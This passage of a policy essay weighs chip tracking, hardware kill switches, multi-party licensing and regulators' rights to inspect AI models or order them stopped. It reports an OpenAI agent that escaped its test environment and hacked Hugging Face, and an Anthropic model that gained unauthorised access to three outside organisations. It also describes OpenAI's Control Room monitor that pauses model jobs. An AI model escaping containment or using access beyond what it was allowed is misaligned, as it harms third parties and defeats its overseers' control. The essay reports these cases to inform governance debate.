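But this is not quite a case of a mandate growing, because Congress had not yet passed one. Nvidia acted under political pressure, three days before Huang's Senate hearing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the company also created a compliance chief position, reporting to Huang and the board. Nvidia changed who must use the tool, but none of the coverage describes a new power to slow or stop a chip. The episode is good evidence that officials and companies will find more uses for an existing tracking system, but it gives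 little reason to expect the system to become a kill switch.

A stronger reason to expect new functions is that location checks leave a large gap. A chip can sit in an approved data centre in Malaysia and pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes an interim rule, issued in November, that tries to close this gap. Martin reported that Nvidia would apply the department's new remote-access rules to servers worldwide, with particular consequences for Malaysia and Singapore. One of the other bills in the defence package also addresses remote use. Officials can't enforce such rules without knowing who is using the chips, and perhaps what for. Collecting that information is much closer to the surveillance Dean Ball objected to than reporting that a chip is somewhere near Singapore.

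Some of the bill's sponsors openly want stronger powers. Foster plans a separate bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips, which could work like offline licensing, depending on its design. FDD Action lists Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as an original cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. But the licensing bill and the AI Kill Switch Act would each need separate votes in Congress, so a member who supports tracking to stop smuggling could still vote against licences.

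The Chip Security Act has so far become weaker. The Senate version, which the U.S. Congress published in May 2025, set a 180-day deadline for location verification. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee accepted audits and company certifications, as well as signals, as verification. Another text from the House Rules Committee (2025), dated 29 August, extended the deadline to a year.

| Text | Deadline | What the mechanism must do | Reports to officials |
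|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days | Carry out location verification | Required within 180 days |
| August 2025 | One year | Permit location verification, using feasible technology | Required within one year |
| March 2026 | One year | Show whether a chip has gone astray, as far as practicable | Required within one year |
| June 2026 | One year | Show whether a chip has gone astray, in line with Commerce's own recommendations | Optional |

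Rehman assumes that industry lobbying caused the delays, but would like a stricter law and admits to having no legal experience. Whatever the cause, the changes show that a proposed mandate can shrink when well-funded companies dislike it.

After the bill passes, though, officials could add requirements without another vote. Within two years, Commerce would have to assess possible improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and it would repeat the assessment annually for three more years. It could then require the improvements it thought appropriate, up to two years after an assessment. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could therefore require new functions as late as the end of 2033, or much sooner if it moved quickly. Officials would have to give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks, but the bill doesn't clearly bar them from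 requiring functions that restrict a chip.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a government unsure about selling chips to the Gulf or Southeast Asia might approve more sales if it could check that the chips stayed there. Buyers in those regions may prefer location tracking to being refused the chips. Commerce's reports to Congress would have to include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, but the department wouldn't have to act on them. Tracking also won't open every market. The same defence package would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, however well Nvidia could track them.

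The critics are right that tracking tends to spread to more companies, and the remote-access problem will probably create demand for information about users. They have less evidence that a location law leads to remote shutdown. Congress could address much of that fear by forbidding disabling functions, rather than saying only that the law does not direct officials to require them.

### What another government could do with the records

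If Commerce used its powers fully, it would hold a list of every advanced AI chip exported under the law, along with each chip's location and current user. Nvidia and other chip makers would hold some of the same information. The jurisdiction argument applies to these records even though nobody could use them to stop a chip.

A host government would learn much more about its neighbours' chips than about those on its own territory, which its police can usually inspect anyway. An intelligence service that stole the whole list could estimate how much computing each country had and see which companies and ministries used it. It could then decide whom to hack, whom to bribe and, in a war, which sites to attack. The list would add more to what is already known about small or discreet installations, and about customers who prefer not to be known, than about the largest data centres, which are hard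 to hide and which their owners often advertise.

The precision of the records would depend on the method. Timed signals create a possible weakness in the chip but locate it only to within about 20 miles. Inspections don't alter the chip, but because they record a street address and the number of chips there, a thief might learn more from the inspectors' files than from the servers' logs.

Foreign governments might also openly ask a company for its chips' location records. A company that runs a tracking service couldn't truthfully reply that it doesn't know where its chips go after a sale. China would have some leverage over Nvidia for as long as Nvidia sells there, though the company has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The bill applies export-control law's existing confidentiality rules to the records, but those rules bind American officials, not foreign courts.

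The bill's concession to foreign law could make this worse. Commerce would have to explain how its rules work in countries with data-localisation laws, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country, and would have to allow flexibility where those laws call for it. If a company complied by storing location records locally, the local police could easily get them.

Some people already want to use the list for other purposes. Rehman wants Congress to make the records compulsory, partly because they could help verify compliance with a future international treaty on AI. Such a treaty might well require the United States to share some of the records with rival governments, which would then have them without needing to steal them.

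These risks are much smaller than those of a key that can switch off chips or open private messages, and Commerce could reduce them further by recording less. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, told the December hearing that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A list that gave only the country would serve that purpose and be far less useful to a thief than one with addresses and customers' names.

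## The case for hardware that no single government controls

A stolen list of chip locations could do harm, but nobody could use it to switch the chips off. Functions that restrict or stop a chip need a stronger defence. In the jurisdiction argument, one keyholder, usually a company, controls these functions, and any government with enough leverage can coerce it. Some hardware designers reply that a chip can be built to require approval from several governments that distrust one another, so that coercing one of them isn't enough.

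ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the fullest version of this reply, three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. The first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), starts from a problem in arms control. Rival states won't limit their AI development without proof that the others are doing the same, but no inspector exists whom all the major powers would trust with their secrets. The report proposes building the inspection into the hardware.

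### An inspector inside the enclosure

Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. It would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all the data and instructions going in and out. Its design would be open source, so any government's engineers could search it for backdoors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that they could also compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips.

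The guarantee processor would sign claims that reveal only what the parties have agreed to reveal. Suppose a developer has promised to train no model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and three chip clusters contribute 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations to one model. The guarantee processors would sign a receipt for each cluster's operations, add up the counts, and sign a statement that the total was below the limit. A rival government could check the signature without learning the exact total or anything else about the model.

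If sensors in the enclosure detected someone trying to open it, they would trigger the erasure of the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the claims. The tamper response could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. A circuit that can destroy a chip is a potential kill switch, so Petrie and colleagues would keep it self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it remotely. Someone who captured the update keys might change the chip's rules but could not set off the fuses. All of this assumes that the enclosure resists tampering, and Petrie and Aarne think a determined state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

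### Verifying and enforcing

In the version of flexHEG that only verifies, owners can run whatever they like. When someone asks for a signed claim, they either produce one or refuse and face consequences outside the chip, such as sanctions or an end to chip sales. The enclosure needs only to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can tell afterwards whether anyone has interfered with it. The enforcing version blocks forbidden work, such as a large training run whose model has not passed a safety test, and its enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules.

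The jurisdiction argument has much less force against the verifying version, which no ministry could use to stop a chip. Petrie and colleagues say that this version would give states no coercive power they don't already have. That is nearly right, but a government could order a company to produce verified claims about its work, and the company would find it harder to lie. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that the technology could make some reporting requirements easier to impose. They stress that the owner would always know what a claim disclosed and could refuse an illegal demand, but that right offers little protection in a country where the demand is legal.

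Petrie and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, in which owners place their own chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot lift it early. Two rival developers could exchange such commitments for six months at a time, and each could verify that the other was bound. Neither would need to give a key to an outside authority.

There is a strategic reason for states to prefer verification too. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of two rival powers, keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let V be the value of winning the race, r the risk that racing ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to break the agreement goes on to win. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement as long as:

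V × (1 − r) × w < 1

With V at 1.5 and r at 10%, the agreement holds if w is below 74%. Enforced rules could raise w, because a state that secretly defeated them could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Under verification alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed. The threshold is sensitive to V, which nobody knows, and drops to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement.

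### Licences as kill switches

Offline licensing lets the licence issuer disable a chip by withholding approval. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable way to build a kill switch. A chip's owner controls which signals reach it and could block a shutdown command, but cannot forge the issuer's signature on a licence.

James Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would use new firmware to add licensing to existing chips. Petrie estimated that this could take less than a year on chips with certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appears to have. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more secure design for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks spread across each one. Each block would check for a current authorisation and, if it found none, stop an operation the chip needs. Ansari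 estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari also notes that using many blocks avoids the single point of failure of a guarantee processor, but loses its single protective boundary.

A switch that works by letting licences expire can be slow. If licences last three months, a chip may run for up to three months after the issuer decides to stop it. To halt a dangerous system within a day, an authority would have to issue licences lasting a day or less, and a diplomatic quarrel or a broken server could then stop chips in lawful use.

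Location restrictions can create a similar power. If a chip must reach a trusted server nearby to keep working, whoever runs the server can shut the chip down by ignoring it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact the servers anonymously, so that the operator would not know which chip to ignore. They also suggest that chips could accept servers run by several states.

### Who would sign

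Petrie's 2024 design has a regulator sign the chip licenses, and it appeals to manufacturers partly because they might be able to sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ramiah and colleagues would let a national regulator or a treaty body set computing quotas and refuse to renew licenses, which they liken to a pause button. If a single national regulator signs the licenses, the jurisdiction argument applies in full.

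Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the other party to a treaty could sign the licences, so two rivals could license each other's chips. An official could deliver a licence on a physical drive, so a data centre would not need an internet connection. Renewal could depend on reports of the chips' activity or location.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that produce the most advanced chips. These states could require several parties to sign before anyone began a frontier training run, which would make smuggled chips less useful. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also allows for approval by several parties. O'Gara and colleagues leave the question of who should issue licences to policymakers, but suggest that engineers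 could help by designing systems in which several parties issue them jointly.

In one arrangement that Aarne and Petrie consider, the government of the country where a chip operates would issue its licence. They admit that this would give that government much more power over individual users. It also comes close to what critics fear, because every country that bought the chips could switch off the ones inside its borders. In another arrangement, a licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. Aarne and Petrie also discuss giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. The blocs would not expect to use this veto regularly, but states that had fallen behind could use it to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology.

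### The arithmetic of joint control

As an illustration, suppose three governments hold keys to a capability, and each has an independent 10% chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. If any one can act alone, the chance of misuse that year is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. If two must agree, it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three must agree, it is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

For n holders of whom k must agree, each with chance p, the general formula is:

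Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j holders out of n. The earlier calculation, in which any one of twenty governments could misuse a capability alone, sets k = 1. The designers are in effect proposing to raise k.

Joint control has a price, because a holder who can stop misuse can also stop legitimate use. Suppose that each government also has an independent 10% chance of refusing a justified request:

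| Approvals needed | Chance of misuse | Chance that a justified request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A single keyholder would score 10% in both columns, so requiring two of three keyholders is the only arrangement here that improves on both. The right choice depends on which mistake is worse. Most people would accept many refusals to prevent one abuse of a power to read private data, but refusing an emergency shutdown might be disastrous.

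Governments shut down a licensed chip by withholding licences. If the chip needs licences from all three governments to run, any one of them can shut it down, and the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 27.1%. If it needs only one licence, all three must refuse, and the chance is 0.1%. Aarne and Petrie have this protection in mind when they suggest accepting a licence from any major state. The drawback is that one friendly government could keep a dangerous data centre running against the wishes of the other two.

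The low figures again assume independence, which is least realistic for allies. If two of the three governments always act together, the chance of misuse under the two-of-three rule rises from 2.8% to 10%, no better than with a single keyholder, because the two allies can outvote the third. If all three must agree, the chance rises tenfold, to 1%. Thefts can also be correlated, since governments that store their keys in the same equipment share its flaws.

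Joint control therefore works best when the holders are rivals, who are also the most likely to block one another. Aarne and Petrie propose that two hostile blocs each make their own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. Countries outside the blocs could trust the device too, unless the blocs colluded. But either processor could stop the chip by producing a mismatch, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a compromised one might be used for sabotage. With three processors and a majority vote, one could fail without stopping the chip.

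### Who approves the next update

Critics of flexible rules can accept this arithmetic and still ask who will decide next year's rules. AI changes quickly and software has bugs, so the guarantee processor must accept updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that it install an update only if a set number of listed parties sign it. But because an update could also change the list or the number of signatures required, a coalition large enough to approve one could use it to remove everyone else.

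Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme avoids this by requiring every approver to sign each change to the rules. The approvers would be a few major states or groups of states. They warn that under majority voting, a coalition could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly in one country, so they expect powerful states to insist on a veto. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, for instance, a state would need four votes to block it alone. Smaller states might have to share one approver's seat.

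Updates must expire if everyone is to follow the latest rules, and this makes a veto dangerous. A state that refused to sign the next version could lock every chip in the system and demand concessions. Its position would be even stronger if it had secretly freed its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version while talks continued. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could attest to the version they run, but a government might claim that some of its chips were lost. Technical safeguards against double signing still need research.

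David Dalrymple, who devised the flexHEG concept, originally wanted rules that would limit all future rules, so that no later update could make a chip report to the authorities. He and the other designers now think early versions probably can't do this. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one, then write permanent firmware that was correct the first time. Even then, the designers see little guarantee that the people who set the rules would limit their own power. They conclude that a device that only verifies, perhaps with voluntary commitments, and has no forced updates would stay closest to the original spirit, and so they concede much of the critics' point about the version that enforces rules.

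They do offer partial protections. A chip could fall back on a permanent set of minimum permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run any computation, and larger ones could always run approved models. This would limit what a hostile majority could take away, but nobody could reliably fix a flaw in it later. Another option is to let rules become looser but never stricter. This would prevent new restrictions for abusive purposes, but also new restrictions in response to a real danger.

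### Compelling the manufacturer

A government might also bypass the approvers and pressure the company that makes the chip. This is a serious problem on existing chips, because firmware changes need the manufacturer's signature. If the joint approval rule is part of that firmware, a government that can force Nvidia to sign a replacement can remove the rule. Licensing schemes that rely on firmware alone therefore remain open to the jurisdiction argument, however many governments must approve.

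The designers propose a dedicated guarantee processor that receives the approvers' public keys during assembly. The manufacturer would not hold enough of the private keys to change the rules on chips it had already sold, even under a court order. It could truthfully say "we cannot", the reply that critics of exceptional access want companies to remain able to give.

A government might instead order the company to build altered devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each major bloc on site, sending randomly chosen processors to testing centres, and examining perhaps one finished device in a thousand in great detail. At that rate, the detailed examination would have a 63% chance of catching at least one device from a batch of 1,000 altered ones, but only about a 10% chance for a batch of 100, so the plan relies on the other checks to catch small batches.

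No signature scheme can stop a state from making new chips without the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie argue that doing so would be slow and visible, giving other states time to react. They add that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Joint control would therefore be much stronger over chips already in use than over the next generation.

### Protections against government abuse

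O'Gara, Petrie and colleagues would limit government misuse partly through law. They would apply the mechanisms only to high-performance data-centre chips, and perhaps only where the danger is so great that punishing a developer afterwards would not be enough. Laws, or even a constitution, could define what officials may see and do. Courts could review their decisions, whistleblowers would have protection, and regulators would report publicly and review the rules at least once a year. These are sensible limits on the government that adopts them, but they would not restrain a foreign government that obtained the same capability.

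The technical protections would go wherever the chip goes. The chip would reject any update that lacked approval from several countries and, where possible, apply agreed rules itself instead of sending data to a regulator. It would share information only with the owner's knowledge and consent. The mechanism's design could be public, while the rest of the chip's design could stay secret. These measures answer the jurisdiction argument more directly, but consent offers little protection where the police can demand it.

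O'Gara and colleagues also point out that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much surveillance power the chips would add. This is a reasonable point about reporting functions, but it is less reassuring about remote shutdown, because facial recognition doesn't let a government turn off a data centre in another country.

The order in which governments and companies build these systems may matter as much as the final design. Petrie and colleagues sketch a path that begins with US export controls and commercial demand for security and reaches international oversight only later, possibly after a serious incident. Aarne and Petrie note that a country enforcing its own export controls would not need hardware that other countries trust. So for some years, one government or its companies could hold the keys to enforcement functions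 built into chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of national requirements, which gives them a commercial reason to support joint control. But the government already holding the keys would have to agree to share them.

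## The case for letting regulators inspect models and order shutdowns

Regulators can inspect an AI model without a special chip, because the developer can show it to them. They want a legal right to see it because developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and outsiders can't check those reports without access. Regulators also want someone other than the owner to be able to stop a dangerous system, since the owner usually loses money by stopping it.

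Regulators rely on developers even for basic facts, such as how much computation a model's training took. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on computing figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties, can't judge whether a company is complying without reliable information about what a model can do and how the company trained it.

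Two incidents in the summer of 2026 strengthened this case. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests. This suggests that voluntary disclosure leaves gaps, though the office also had some reason to use its new powers.

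Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and that no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. Even with access to a model, an inspector could repeat every test the company ran and still not know why it stopped testing.

### From answers to weights

The most limited form of access lets officials send a model questions and read the answers. That is enough to test whether the model will help plan a cyberattack, and it usually gives a hostile government little that a paying customer couldn't get. The exceptions are unreleased models and versions without the refusals that companies train into their products. Testers often want a version without refusals because it shows what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. A ministry with the same access could let its own hackers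 use the model until the company closed the account.

Internal documents show how a company tested a model, what went wrong and how the company watches for misuse. A hostile government could use them to learn what the monitoring misses. The AI Office's requests cover how companies monitor the use of their models, according to a speech by the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, that Constantin quotes. Records about users are more sensitive than a description of the monitoring system, which contains no information about individuals, because the police could use conversation logs to identify a dissident or a journalist's source.

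Officials with access to source code (the programs that train and run the model) can check that a safeguard the company describes exists. The same access would let a hostile government copy the company's methods and look for security flaws. The company could fix the flaws afterwards, but it couldn't make its methods secret again.

Inspectors may want the weights because some safety tests examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor it. Ball points out that they can also remove its safeguards, often with very little computing. A government with a copy could use the model for surveillance, propaganda or hacking for as long as it had enough chips to run it.

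Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, each taking two bytes, occupies two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The copy works exactly like the original and needs no login or update from the developer, who may not know it exists. With query access, every answer comes from the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off that access at any time. The developer can't take back answers it has already given, and a large collection could help someone train an imitation, but they would still have to do the training and might end up with a weaker model.

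### What the legal texts demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. After consulting a board of member states, the AI Office may evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union (European Commission, *Article 92*). Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million.

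The AI Office began with formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Article 92 mentions source code and access through APIs, the channels that programs use to send a model queries, but not weights. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under these rules, the Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is interacting with it. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation.

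The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass. But the company would also use those logs to notice if an inspector, or a thief using an inspector's account, was copying the weights, so a hostile government would want to imitate this provision more than any other in the European rules.

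Britain has no comparable power, so developers can refuse its AI Security Institute's tests or set conditions.

In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Hawley said the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The bill covers systems whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever a testing programme needed, which might include the code, training data and weights. They could not release a system without complying, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

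The European rules refer to "access to model weights", which a company could grant on its own machines, while the Senate bill would require developers to "provide" the weights to the Secretary, which seems to mean handing over a copy. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the bill has no rule about returning or destroying what the department had collected. It also has no confidentiality clause.

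China acted before any of these. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to cooperate with inspections. Providers must explain the source, size and labelling of their training data and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors the necessary technical and data support. The measures don't mention model weights, though "necessary" support could include them.

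| Legal text | Who can demand access | What officials can get | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 92 and the 2026 rules | European Commission | Anything from queries to weights and employee-level access | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| UK: voluntary testing | Nobody | Whatever the developer agrees to | No legal penalty |
| US: Senate bill of 2025 | Secretary of Energy | Code, training data and weights | No release, and at least $1 million a day |
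| China: measures of 2023 | Government regulators | Explanations of data and algorithms, with technical support | Warnings, then possible suspension of the service |

### Whether China needed a precedent

The Chinese duty, as written, looks milder than the European one, and inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, much as they must under the European rules. The rules differ in the legal and political system around them. Chinese providers must keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values", and a company that thinks an inspector has gone too far has little prospect of an independent hearing.

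China's measures took effect about ten months before the EU adopted its AI Act and two years before the Senate bill. This timing is evidence against one form of the jurisdiction argument, that a democracy's law encourages worse governments to make the same demand. The Chinese government wanted control over what chatbots tell the public and needed no Western example to legislate for it. Chinese developers would have to open their systems to Chinese inspectors even if the EU had never written Article 92.

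The argument about capability is stronger, but only partly right. Developers already have the weights because they need them to run their models, so an inspection law doesn't create the basic ability to hand them over. But it may create a convenient procedure for giving governments access. Once a company has set up employee-level accounts without logging for European evaluators, another government can ask for the same accounts, and the company can no longer object that they would take months to arrange. This concern is serious for the more intrusive kinds of access but minimal for queries, which developers already sell.

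Chinese law is also a poor test of what happens to American developers, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China and Beijing has little leverage over either company. A demand for employee-level access from a repressive government in a country where a developer has staff and customers would be better evidence. If that government cited the European rules, critics would have a strong case.

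### Ordering a model to stop

One argument for letting regulators shut down a model is that its developer may pay for only part of the damage it causes. Suppose that shutting down a model would cost its developer $100 million, and that leaving it running might cause $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $1 billion. A developer that considered only money would shut the model down if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%, because 10% of $1 billion is $100 million. Counting everyone's losses, a shutdown would be worthwhile above 1%. If the chance were between 1% and 10%, a regulator's order could prevent harm that the developer has no financial reason to prevent.

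Officials have the opposite bias. They lose no revenue when a model stops, and the public will blame them for a disaster. If the shutdown in the example also cost customers $400 million, the right threshold would be 5%, and an official who overlooked those losses would act too soon. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real probabilities well, but the example shows why people who trust neither companies nor ministries want clear legal conditions for a shutdown order.

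In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, not weights that other people had downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it dropped the shutdown duty.

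SB 1047 mainly concerned whether a company could stop its model. The 2026 proposals, such as Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, also address who can order the company to do so. The Senate's evaluation bill does not authorize such orders, but it would bar a developer that withheld information from releasing its model.

The EU already has something close to a shutdown power. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Under the July regulation, it can also take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears at first sight to have broken the law.

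These powers apply to a market, so they could stop a company from offering a model to Europeans but not from running it in an American data centre. Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption excludes developers' testing entirely. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face escaped from a test. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not have covered that test, which led to one of the incidents the Commission is investigating.

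### The switch that OpenAI already has

Developers have their own stop controls. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs that use models across the company's research computers. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how Control Room works. A second model monitors the first model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, a delay OpenAI is trying to remove. If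 Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request until service returns.

This resembles offline licensing for chips, except that OpenAI issues the permission and can withdraw it in seconds. It has a similar drawback, since a fault in one system can halt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI evidently thinks the benefit is worth the risk, because the system covers all its research on its most advanced models. The company says its public services have separate means of taking a model offline.

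OpenAI also halts the process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A minister could hardly act that quickly, and the House bill would require consultations and a formal finding before any order. A government's power to issue orders would therefore be most useful when a company had missed a danger or refused to act on it.

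A shutdown law would give regulators the legal right to order a company such as OpenAI to do something it can already do. Any government with enough leverage over OpenAI can already demand that it stop a model. The law would also prevent the company from removing this capability later to escape such demands, but that is a small loss, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off and could lose the ability to stop it everywhere only by giving away the weights. The law would change more for companies with no central system for stopping their models, which would have to build one that a foreign government could then ask them to use.

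A developer's switch also does less than a kill switch built into chips, because it stops only the developer's own computing, not machines that belong to somebody else. Using it can still hurt customers who rely on the model, and governments do pressure developers over how their models may be used, as the Pentagon has in its dispute with Anthropic. But a foreign ministry that forced OpenAI to halt its models could not use the same system to turn off a rival's data centre.

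### Limits on the inspectors

One answer that supporters of compulsory access give to the jurisdiction argument is to keep inspectors on the developer's premises. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Inspectors could examine the weights on the company's machines and leave without a copy. This arrangement is much harder to abuse than an account that works from anywhere, because a government that wanted the same access would have to send people to the building, often in a country whose authorities could refuse them entry. It offers less protection to a developer whose offices are in the country trying to abuse the access.

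Another answer is the sealed-off testing O'Gara and colleagues describe, in which officials never get the weights. This would suit tests that use only a model's answers. It is harder to reconcile with the European rules when an evaluator wants to examine or change the model's internals, because the rules forbid technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep the weights sealed.

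Legislators could also give this access to private inspectors. Ball has proposed that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that choose to take part, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July of that year, licensed organisations would similarly assess how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks. They would have to show independence from the AI industry to get a licence. But the jurisdiction argument is about independence from governments, and a Commerce Department official would grant and revoke the licences. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive certain reports, so more offices would hold sensitive information about each developer.

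A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, but it must normally comply in the meantime unless the judges suspend the decision. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond in writing to its preliminary findings. The company can also object to an outside expert who isn't independent, and outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. The Senate bill creates no appeal process of its own, so developers would have to rely on the general law on suing federal agencies.

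These protections make European access much safer for a developer than the same access in a country without independent judges. They can't protect a developer in such a country, and neither the Commission nor a court in Luxembourg can recall weights that another government has copied. Lawmakers could remove much of that danger by letting inspectors examine weights only on the developer's machines and forbidding copies.

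## The objection from countries that depend on foreign chips and models

When asked which government could do the most harm with a chip's location reports or off-switch, American lawmakers usually think of China, and Chinese officials think of the United States. A buyer in Denmark or Malaysia might worry about either, and might change its mind after an election. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that no accepted body decides which governments are trustworthy. Countries that import their chips can add that even an honest ranking would depend on who drew it up and when.

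For these countries, the most dangerous government may be the one that required the mechanism, because it doesn't have to steal a key or put pressure on a foreign company. Suppose, using invented figures, that a buyer thinks a hostile neighbour has a 10% chance of obtaining a shutdown key, and a 40% chance of using it against the buyer if it does. The risk from the neighbour is 4%. If the friendly government that required the mechanism certainly has access and there is a 5% chance that it will use the key against the buyer, the risk from that government is 5%. The buyer then faces more risk from the friendly government, even though the neighbour would be eight times as likely to use a key if it had one.

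### China's complaint about the H20

Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

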